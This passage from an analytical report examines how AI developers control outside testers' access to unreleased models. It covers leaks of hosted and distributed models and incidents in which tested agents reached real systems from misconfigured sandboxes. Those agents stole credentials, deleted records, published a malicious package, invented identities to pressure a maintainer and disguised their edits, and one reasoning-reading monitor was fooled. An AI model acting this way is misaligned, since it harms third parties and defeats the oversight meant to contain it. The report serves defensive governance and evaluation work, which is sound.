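OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that no artist had to give feedback or use the tool. It said that hundreds of artists had helped it choose features and safeguards and had received free access, and that it would continue to support artists through grants and events. It did not accept the description of the programme as unpaid labour.

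OpenAI's point about consent has some force, since the artists had chosen to take part and got some value from early use of an expensive tool. But what they did voluntarily could still be work, and OpenAI itself said they had shaped the product. Its public answer dealt less directly with the complaint about publicity. If OpenAI approved each video before an artist could share it, selective approval could make Sora look better than it was. The same can happen when a company approves evaluation reports before release.

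The artists announced the breach themselves, so OpenAI did not have to look for it. After about three hours, the company suspended Sora for all the early artists, which cut off the public page but also took access away from testers who had shared nothing. Videos that visitors had already made remained in circulation. OpenAI does not appear to have sued anyone. It released Sora to paying customers in several countries on 9 December, less than two weeks after the breach.

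The main penalty for breaking the programme's rules was loss of access, and an artist who already regards that access as exploitation has little reason to fear losing it. Payment or a fairer approval rule might have done more to prevent this leak than a stricter ban on sharing. Those changes would not have helped in the other two cases, since neither, as far as anyone knows, involved a protest over how the developer treated its testers.

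### Claude Mythos Preview: a contractor's access

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) says Glasswing's access was meant for defensive use. Separately, CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic used a small number of outside vendors in developing its models. The people who gained access without permission did so through a vendor.

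Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) gave the first account, based on documents and one anonymous person. The group met on Discord, a chat platform, in a channel devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Landymore, writing for Futurism, reported that the source claimed to have had permission to use Anthropic's evaluation technology through this work. The group combined the member's access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to work out where to find Mythos.

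On this account, there were two separate failures. Other people used the contractor's access, which any ordinary access agreement would forbid. That access also seems to have included a model that Anthropic had announced only for selected organisations. Neither the vendor nor its contract is public, so the contractor may have had permission to work on Mythos. If not, a technical rule limiting each account to the models its user needed could have kept the group from using Mythos even after the contractor shared the login.

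The group appears to have got in on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the programme, and to have used the model regularly from then on. Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. Its source had supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access still worked at the time of the demonstration. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's statement that the group still had access.

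Anthropic said on 21 April that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendor environments (AFP, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). It told CBS News that it had detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems. This does not establish how many people had used Mythos or what they had done with it. An article on the site TechYes points out that a reporter, rather than Anthropic, uncovered the breach, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it was investigating a report. The article also asks whether the breach was an isolated incident.

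The source said that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. According to SiliconANGLE, the members reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. This claim is self-serving, and nobody outside the group has confirmed it. If it is true, the group's restraint reduced the harm but also made the breach harder to find, because a system that looks for cyberattacks is unlikely to flag an unauthorized user's harmless requests. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

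Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. It has not said publicly when it closed the route, whether the contractor lost their job or whether it took action against the vendor. The access lasted at least about two weeks. Some Glasswing members were still using Mythos Preview in June, so the breach did not end the programme.

David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. The chance of a leak does rise with the number of users. If each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing access, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 percent with 50 users and about 95 percent with 3,000. However, the reported route did not pass through the approved companies, so an estimate of the risk should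 also count vendors and their workers, who don't appear on a list of programme partners.

Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could breach the model, China must already have done so. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) asks why anyone should assume that foreign intelligence agencies had not done the same. The suspicion is reasonable, since an agency could recruit or blackmail a contractor. But the group had an insider's help, and its success is not evidence that another party got in. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 20 percent probability that a China-linked entity had obtained meaningful access before 12 June.

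Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had failed "at its weakest link". That seems to fit the reported route, because Anthropic had limited the preview to selected partners, but someone who worked for an outside contractor had access that mattered just as much. The US cybersecurity agency CISA apparently had no access to Mythos at the time.

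### Cutting off a login and recalling a copy

The three cases differ most in what the developer could do afterwards.

| Case | What outsiders obtained | How the breach came to light | How long the outsiders' access lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Copies of the weights | The leaker posted a public link | Indefinitely |
| Sora, 2024 | Use of a hosted model | The artists announced it | About three hours |
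| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a hosted model | A source told Bloomberg | At least about two weeks; the end date is not public |

When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through a server that the developer or a vendor controls. If the developer cancels a credential, anyone who borrowed it immediately loses access to the model. Meta could cancel a researcher's licence, but the researcher's copy of the model would still work, as would every copy made from it. Mistral likewise could not disable copies of the model that became known as Miqu after an employee of one of its early-access customers leaked the weights in January 2024. This difference between hosted models and distributed copies does not depend on how honest the testers are.

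People who have a copy of a model can also ignore limits on what it may be used for. Someone running LLaMA at home could remove its licence notice and fine-tune it for a forbidden use without leaving a record on Meta's servers. Visitors to the Sora page, by contrast, could only send requests that OpenAI's system accepted, and OpenAI could have changed which requests it accepted while they were using the page.

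A developer that hosts its model can end a breach, but only after it learns of the breach and acts, which can be slow. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally published an API key on GitHub that worked for unreleased and private models. The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when the firm contacted xAI's security team, according to the journalist Brian Krebs. A tester could also leak a key this way. Keys that expire after a week would have limited the exposure even if nobody had read the warning.

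Other leaks from this period involved information more than access. In August 2025 GitHub, which offers OpenAI's models in its coding assistant, published a description of GPT-5 shortly before the launch and then removed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the first public news of Mythos came from a security lapse that left details of the model in a publicly accessible database. Tester agreements could not have prevented that lapse, because no tester was involved.

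A developer also cannot recall what people have already taken from a hosted model. Videos stay on viewers' computers, and someone who used a model to find a software flaw still knows about it. Someone with enough time can collect thousands of answers and use them to train another model, which may reproduce some of the original's abilities. People keep little of value from three hours of public access to a video generator, but they could keep much more from two weeks with a model that finds security flaws, even if the developer then ends all access.

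Despite these limits, hosted access gives testers what they need for most evaluations, with a much smaller possible loss than a local copy carries. Some research still benefits from a local copy, for instance when a laboratory wants to repeat an experiment years later without depending on the developer. For such work, a developer might reasonably hand over an older or weaker model whose permanent loss it could accept.

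Individual credentials also make cutting off access fairer. OpenAI suspended all its early-access artists to stop one group, and Anthropic disabled two models worldwide because it could not distinguish users by nationality. A developer that gives each tester a separate account, and records the person and organisation it belongs to, can often close only the rule-breaker's account and let everyone else keep working.

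## Keeping a tested model inside its test environment

An approved evaluator can protect its passwords and keep to the agreed purpose but still cause harm if the model acts outside the test. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems from test environments built by the evaluation firm Irregular, and models under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took action against real people. No tester in these cases is reported to have leaked a secret or shared a login.

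The tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges. The evaluator hides secret information, the "flag", on a machine in a simulated network and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. The model works for hours without human help. Evaluators usually switch off the filters that block hacking in public products, because they want to measure the model's full capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), such tests also favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. At that scale, even behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs is likely to turn up.

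With the filters off, the test environment is the main protection for outsiders. Evaluators therefore run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that normally has no route to the internet. A developer that builds its own sandbox is clearly responsible for it, but responsibility is harder to assign when a vendor builds it. Irregular built the environments for Anthropic's tests and chose the fictional targets, while Anthropic supplied the model, wrote the prompt and held the transcripts. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment gave it a live connection.

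### The incidents at Irregular

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents across six runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from a single run.

In the incident Anthropic considered the most damaging, Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. The model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's September account, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

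In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a site where Python programmers get ready-made code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

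The other developers have told the public less.

| Developer | What its models reached from Irregular's environments | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations' systems, and further third parties' systems in the fourth incident | 30 July; the fourth incident in September |
| OpenAI | A website | 4 August |
| Meta | An outside company's service | First week of August |
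| Google | Three companies' systems | 18 September |

The website that OpenAI's model exploited also shared its name with a fictional target. This is so similar to the Opus 4.7 incident that the two developers may have been running the same challenge. OpenAI reported that its model had found and used credentials to operate the site, and that Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data.

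Google's incidents took place in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four companies' cases were part of the same issue. Anthropic's fourth incident dates from January, so Irregular's clients were running models in wrongly connected environments over at least four months, and nobody noticed until July.

### How the incidents came to light

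On 21 July OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident in which its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and entered Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its records for similar incidents on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two that it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

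Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. It says it told the relevant developers in late July, but Anthropic had found the problem itself and told Irregular. Without Anthropic's search, Irregular's other clients might have gone on using the same environments.

The public found out more slowly. On 7 August, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that a spokesperson had declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. If Irregular had notified all four developers in July, Google already knew. Irregular may have had little choice, because an evaluator bound by terms like OpenAI's could hardly name another client without permission. But its silence kept Google, one of the four affected developers, out of the public record for six weeks, and outsiders could not judge how far the problem extended.

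Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The company used an AI agent to search quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also turned out to have internet access. The missed set included the fourth incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate.

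Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This result is more convincing than that of the earlier search because the scan looked for evidence of a connection in the transcripts themselves. The earlier search relied partly on Anthropic's beliefs about which environments were connected, and those beliefs had already proved wrong. One remaining weakness is that Claude, which reviewed the flagged transcripts, is Anthropic's own model.

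The first search found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how often a model will attack a real system when it can, because Claude may have had no connection in most of the other runs.

The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If an evaluator had zero data retention, the developer would have no transcripts and would have to rely on the evaluator to do the search.

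### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had opened the connection on purpose because it wanted the test to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and because the agents needed to download tools. AISI had also disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that later that day the institute disabled access to the tested models for all its users and briefed authorities including the National Cyber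 Security Centre. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no recorded violations in a combined 44 runs.

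In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several identities and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept its malicious code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

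According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what they could and could not do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. These problems with the prompt explain only part of the misbehavior, because agents in other runs misbehaved despite having the instructions they needed.

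AISI says it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It also had some warning that models do not stick to the intended way of solving a task. On 21 July, a week before the alarm, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

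AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August and published its report the next day, after notifying GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. It also searched past transcripts for earlier cases it might have missed. When the incident became public, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* put the number of transcripts at around 40,000. AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. By then AISI had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests.

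### The practices Anthropic asked testers to adopt

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August it announced that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own sandboxes, agents or test software. Anthropic also follows them internally, and restarted the outside evaluations on this basis.

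**Isolation.** By default, the evaluator runs the model in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox connects only to the developer's interface for the model, and the keys to that interface stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator verifies this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This check of the configuration would probably have exposed the open connections at Irregular. The rule for tests that need the internet would have required AISI to discuss a routine setting with Anthropic.

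Before a run, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator also confirms that the challenge has a solution, because an agent that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Claude did this in at least two of the incidents at Irregular, and the faulty prompts at AISI created a similar problem.

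**Explicit scope.** Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the false claim gives the model a reason to treat everything it reaches as simulated. Anthropic's own prompts had made the false claim and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

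**Live monitoring.** An automated monitor is given the scope of the test and follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. The seven affected runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

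These practices address the known failures well, but a test without internet access may underestimate a model that would use online tools in a real attack, which is why AISI allowed access. A small academic group may also struggle to provide a second sandbox and close supervision. Anthropic's list also sets no deadline, after the monitor stops a run, for telling the developer, the vendor's other clients or the people whose systems the model entered.

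In its August announcement, Anthropic said it had asked partners to accept best practices. In September it called them "requirements" that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This implies that an evaluator who refuses them will not get the model, although Anthropic has not explained in either post how it checks compliance.

### Reviews and government guidance

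On 4 August, OpenAI announced a broader review of how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Irregular said it was developing a white paper on containment and how to run cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI planned to take part.

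METR's investigation offers a check on Anthropic's own account. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information with its investigators. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, and in August the two were still settling its scope.

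*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers some of what Anthropic's list left out. Its ten practices for developers and evaluators of highly capable agents include stating the task's limits, restricting network access to an approved list where possible, building ways to end a run quickly, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. It advises organisations to design their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration errors, which means they shouldn't treat an unnoticed gap as harmless. The guidance is voluntary, though CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing test sandboxes.

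Australia followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which specifically covers tests with reduced safeguards. It warns organisations against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends using credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing emergency shutdowns.

### Misconfiguration or misbehaviour?

Constantin argues that the incidents at Irregular reflect a problem with managing a supplier, because they share a single cause, one badly configured environment. They would have been evidence about what models can do if four developers had independently lost control of four models. There is good evidence for Constantin's reading. The connection was open, so the models did not have to break out of anything, and their prompts told them they were in a simulation and ordered them to attack. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would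 have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended.

In July Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but it retracted this in September. The company had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated. It now thinks this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the models continue the task.

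Anthropic's experiments support the change. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and altered the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

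The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. The research model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign in July. But it kept attacking in most replays of the run, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

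In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

In the original runs at AISI, Mythos 5 broke the limits in 21 percent of its runs and five other models did so in none, although AISI had given all of them internet access. This comparison is rough because some of the difference may have come from how the runs were linked, since agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left. A weaker model may also get stuck before it has a chance to misbehave.

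A configuration error therefore explains how the models at Irregular reached real systems, but it does not fully explain why they attacked them. Containment will probably still be necessary for some time, even as models improve. In Anthropic's simulated version of a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said before acting that the test was a simulation, and they were right.

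An evaluator cannot retrain the model it is testing, but it can control the network. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The evidence of misbehaviour also favours controls that do not depend on the model's reasoning, such as a firewall that blocks every unapproved address. When Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

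### Did anyone break an agreement?

Irregular's contracts are not public. If they required an isolated environment, the open connection was a breach, even though it was accidental. OpenAI says the tests were intended to be isolated, which suggests at least a shared expectation. Anthropic attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, which suggests that the requirement may not have been clearly specified in writing.

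The developers' later actions also suggest that important terms were missing or vague. Anthropic asked its partners to commit to verifying isolation and monitoring runs, which would have been unnecessary if their contracts already required it. It also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI's review was meant to set expectations on many of the same points. Anthropic acknowledges that either it or Irregular could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly, and apparently neither made sure that the other was doing so. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to improve its procedures, but it does not settle who would have to compensate a company whose records a model deleted.

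AISI does not appear to have broken its agreements with the developers. Internet access was standard in its cyber testing, and as a trusted partner it was allowed to disable the filters. In its account, OpenAI thanks the institute and alleges no violation. The gap was a missing rule in the prompt, which is a technical control rather than a contract because a model cannot be held to a promise. However, GitHub told AISI that some of the agents' actions had violated GitHub's terms of service.

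The US guidance avoids part of this difficulty by defining a "control incident" to cover significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's explicit *or implicit* limits, whether or not they affect anyone outside. AISI's incident would qualify even though nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. The definition makes it harder for an organisation to treat an incident as unreportable just because it broke no written rule, but it does not establish who is liable.

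Future agreements could assign these duties according to what each party controls. The evaluator or its vendor controls the network, so it could test the connection before each run and send the result to the developer. Until the result arrives, the developer could leave on the filters it controls. Agreements could also give whoever first finds an intrusion a fixed number of hours to notify the other party and the owner of the affected system. They could give a vendor with several clients advance permission to warn all of them.

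## Monitoring what testers do with a hosted model

A sealed test environment keeps the model contained but does little to stop a tester from lending out a password or using the access for a private purpose. But a developer that hosts the model can record each request. The record's usefulness depends largely on whether the developer knows what the tester was supposed to be doing.

### What each record can reveal

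When an evaluator sends a prompt to an unreleased model, the developer can log the account, API key, network address and time, as well as the text and length of both the prompt and the model's output.

| Record | Violation it could reveal | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account and key | Use of a model outside the approval, or after the work has ended | A borrowed key looks the same as its owner's |
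| Network address | Shared credentials, such as one account active in Leeds and Lima within ten minutes | Honest testers travel and use cloud servers |
| Volume and timing | Bulk copying of outputs to train another model | Large evaluations also run day and night |
| Prompts | Use for a forbidden purpose | The same words can serve an honest or a dishonest purpose |
| Outputs | What the tester obtained, such as working attack code | The log ends when the text leaves the server |

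OpenAI makes the first two records more informative in Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite, which gives approved defenders models that refuse fewer requests. These customers may use only the organisation, workspace and project named in their approval, and may not resell or relay the access. For GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a separate approval, requests must also come from an approved network address, so a stolen key would not work from any other address. Since 1 September 2026 individual users have had to adopt hardware security keys (physical devices for signing in), according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). An address list might have stopped the Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview, unless its members were working through the contractor's own machines.

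Relayed requests, like those in the Sora protest, are harder to recognise because they may all come from one account and one address. The number of requests is a better clue, since one artist is unlikely to want hundreds of unrelated videos in an hour.

Developers can also limit how much testers use a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists limits on the rate of output among the ways to stop someone extracting a model's weights through an interface. A cap slows copying even if nobody reads the logs, but a low one could make an evaluation impossible. An evaluator who runs 200 tasks 1,000 times each needs 200,000 runs. A more practical approach would be to ask evaluators in advance how many runs they plan and investigate any large excess.

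Developers can log access to documents in the same way. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and which files they opened. But server logs don't record what a tester does elsewhere. If a tester describes the model to a journalist or photographs the screen, the log shows an ordinary session. The developer might later use it to work out whose session a published answer came from, but it gives no warning of the leak.

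### Comparing activity with the agreed scope

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Red teamers do this too, as part of their job. A filter that alerted staff to every such attempt would alert them constantly, but if the developer switches the filter off for the test, it also stops receiving alerts about real misuse.

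The developer needs a record of what the tester has agreed to do. For example, a contract might let three named people attack a model's biological safeguards from 1 to 20 March, using about 50,000 requests. An ordinary misuse filter would flag both a question about growing a pathogen and a request for help breaking into a hospital's network, but only the first would be expected under this contract. A request from a fourth person, or one sent on 2 April, would break the agreement even if the prompt were harmless.

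Someone has to write this scope in a form that software can check, and update it as the work changes. Good testers follow unexpected leads, so if the scope is too narrow, the software would flag useful research. Even with a well-drafted scope, the developer could not always distinguish a biologist who wanted the pathogen from one who was testing the safeguards, because both could ask the same questions. The developer has to rely on vetting to guard against the first.

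The monitor that Anthropic asked cyber evaluators to run in August 2026 works on this principle, since the evaluator gives it the scope of the exercise. But it is meant to catch a model that attacks the wrong target, and because the evaluator runs it, a dishonest evaluator could give it a false scope or turn it off. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's advice that Daybreak users specify the authorised systems and actions and enforce them through permission settings.

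### Why most alarms will be false

When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Anthropic's first search after the incidents at Irregular can illustrate the problem, since it found only 6 affected runs among 141,006. Those runs involved misbehaving models, and no developer has published a comparable rate for testers.

Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of violating runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. With 6 violating runs and 141,000 others, it raises about 6 true alarms and 141 false ones, so only about 4 percent of its alarms are correct. The table compares this monitor with one that has a tenth of its false-alarm rate, and with an ordinary misuse filter that we assume flags 90 percent of legitimate red-teaming runs.

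| Share of legitimate runs flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 126,900 | About 6 | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 141 | About 6 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | About 6 | 30% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold makes each alarm about seven times as likely to be correct. Catching all six violations instead of 99 percent of them would leave the share of correct alarms at about 4 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 24,000 legitimate runs. Developers therefore have more to gain from reducing false alarms, which a recorded scope helps them do, than from catching the last few violations.

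A monitor is still worth having when only 4 percent of the transcripts it flags are flagged correctly. It narrows 141,006 transcripts to 147, which one person could read in about two weeks at half an hour each. If that person instead read 147 transcripts chosen at random, the chance of including any of the six correctly flagged ones would be about 0.6 percent.

The developer's automatic response to an alarm should depend on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. Suspending a tester after every alarm would be unjustified about 24 times in 25. Stopping a single run would do much less harm. For its internal cyber evaluations, Anthropic now has a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Losing 141 legitimate runs out of 141,000 would be tolerable, but the losses might not be evenly spread, since an evaluator with an unusual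 method could trigger the same false alarm in every run.

### What a developer learns from an evaluator's prompts

Someone usually has to read the transcripts to separate true alarms from false ones. If the developer reads them, it sees the evaluator's test questions and could train on them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student seeing an exam in advance. A developer that reads the transcripts during the evaluation also learns which concern the evaluator is pursuing. It could then prepare a rebuttal, or end access before the evaluator has enough evidence.

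*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to fully trust evaluators' independence or results unless they have adequate privacy. It criticises earlier research on evaluator access for concentrating on the developer's security.

OpenAI has promised since March 2023 not to train on data that customers send through its API unless they opt in. This helps, but an evaluator has no easy way to check it. Developers that sign the EU code go further and commit not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This commitment does not cover account records or network addresses. It also allows a developer to make permission a condition of access, which an evaluator that depends on the access may find hard to refuse.

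### Zero data retention and what it costs

Zero data retention is the strictest of the standard privacy options. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts, responses and automated classifier results for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where this is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. With zero data retention, OpenAI leaves the prompts and responses out of these logs. Customers need OpenAI's approval for this, and they become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Part of the enforcement therefore passes to the customer, whose use OpenAI can no longer observe closely.

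OpenAI still has some information about customers with zero data retention. Its terms distinguish customer content from account information and usage statistics, so it can presumably notice a surge in requests. Automated checks also examine each request as it arrives. Some features are not eligible for zero data retention. Fine-tuning a model through the standard interface, for example, leaves data on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it. Fine-tuning is part of the deeper access that Charnock and colleagues recommend for evaluators, so evaluators who use the most revealing methods may have the least privacy unless OpenAI gives them special terms.

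The main loss for enforcement is that the developer cannot connect one request with another. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately and can miss people who probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. That last pattern would be especially hard to spot among testers, whose work is research. Stolen credentials are also difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The developer also cannot review old transcripts the way Anthropic did in July.

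Anthropic decided in June 2026 that this was too much to give up for its strongest models, and it now keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default. The models listed in *Covered Models* include Mythos 5.2, which only approved partners can use. A temporary exception lets eligible businesses use zero data retention with the Fable models, which have more safeguards, but not with Mythos. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read retained conversations, for example after an automated flag, and records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

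OpenAI still offers zero data retention, but it can withdraw it from a particular customer for a given model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before withdrawing it, which is fair to honest customers but gives a dishonest one time to stop before the logging begins.

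Access to models with fewer safeguards is more restricted. In April 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense* reported that permissive cyber models might come with extra limits when used with zero data retention. By November, Daybreak customers had to set up a new monitoring system, Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

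### Logs held by the tester or a third party

With Private Safety Processing, the customer stores the conversations and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation to appeal. Anthropic planned to introduce its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. That system also keeps the logs in the customer's cloud account, but sends the alerts to the customer's own staff.

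Both companies designed these systems for businesses such as banks, and the systems would work differently for testers. Anthropic's version suits an organisation that wants to catch a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password. If the organisation itself is breaking the agreement, it still receives the alert. OpenAI's version avoids this problem, but a red teamer would constantly set off serious alerts, and OpenAI could not read the conversations to check whether they were within the agreed scope of the testing. The automated system would also need information about that scope.

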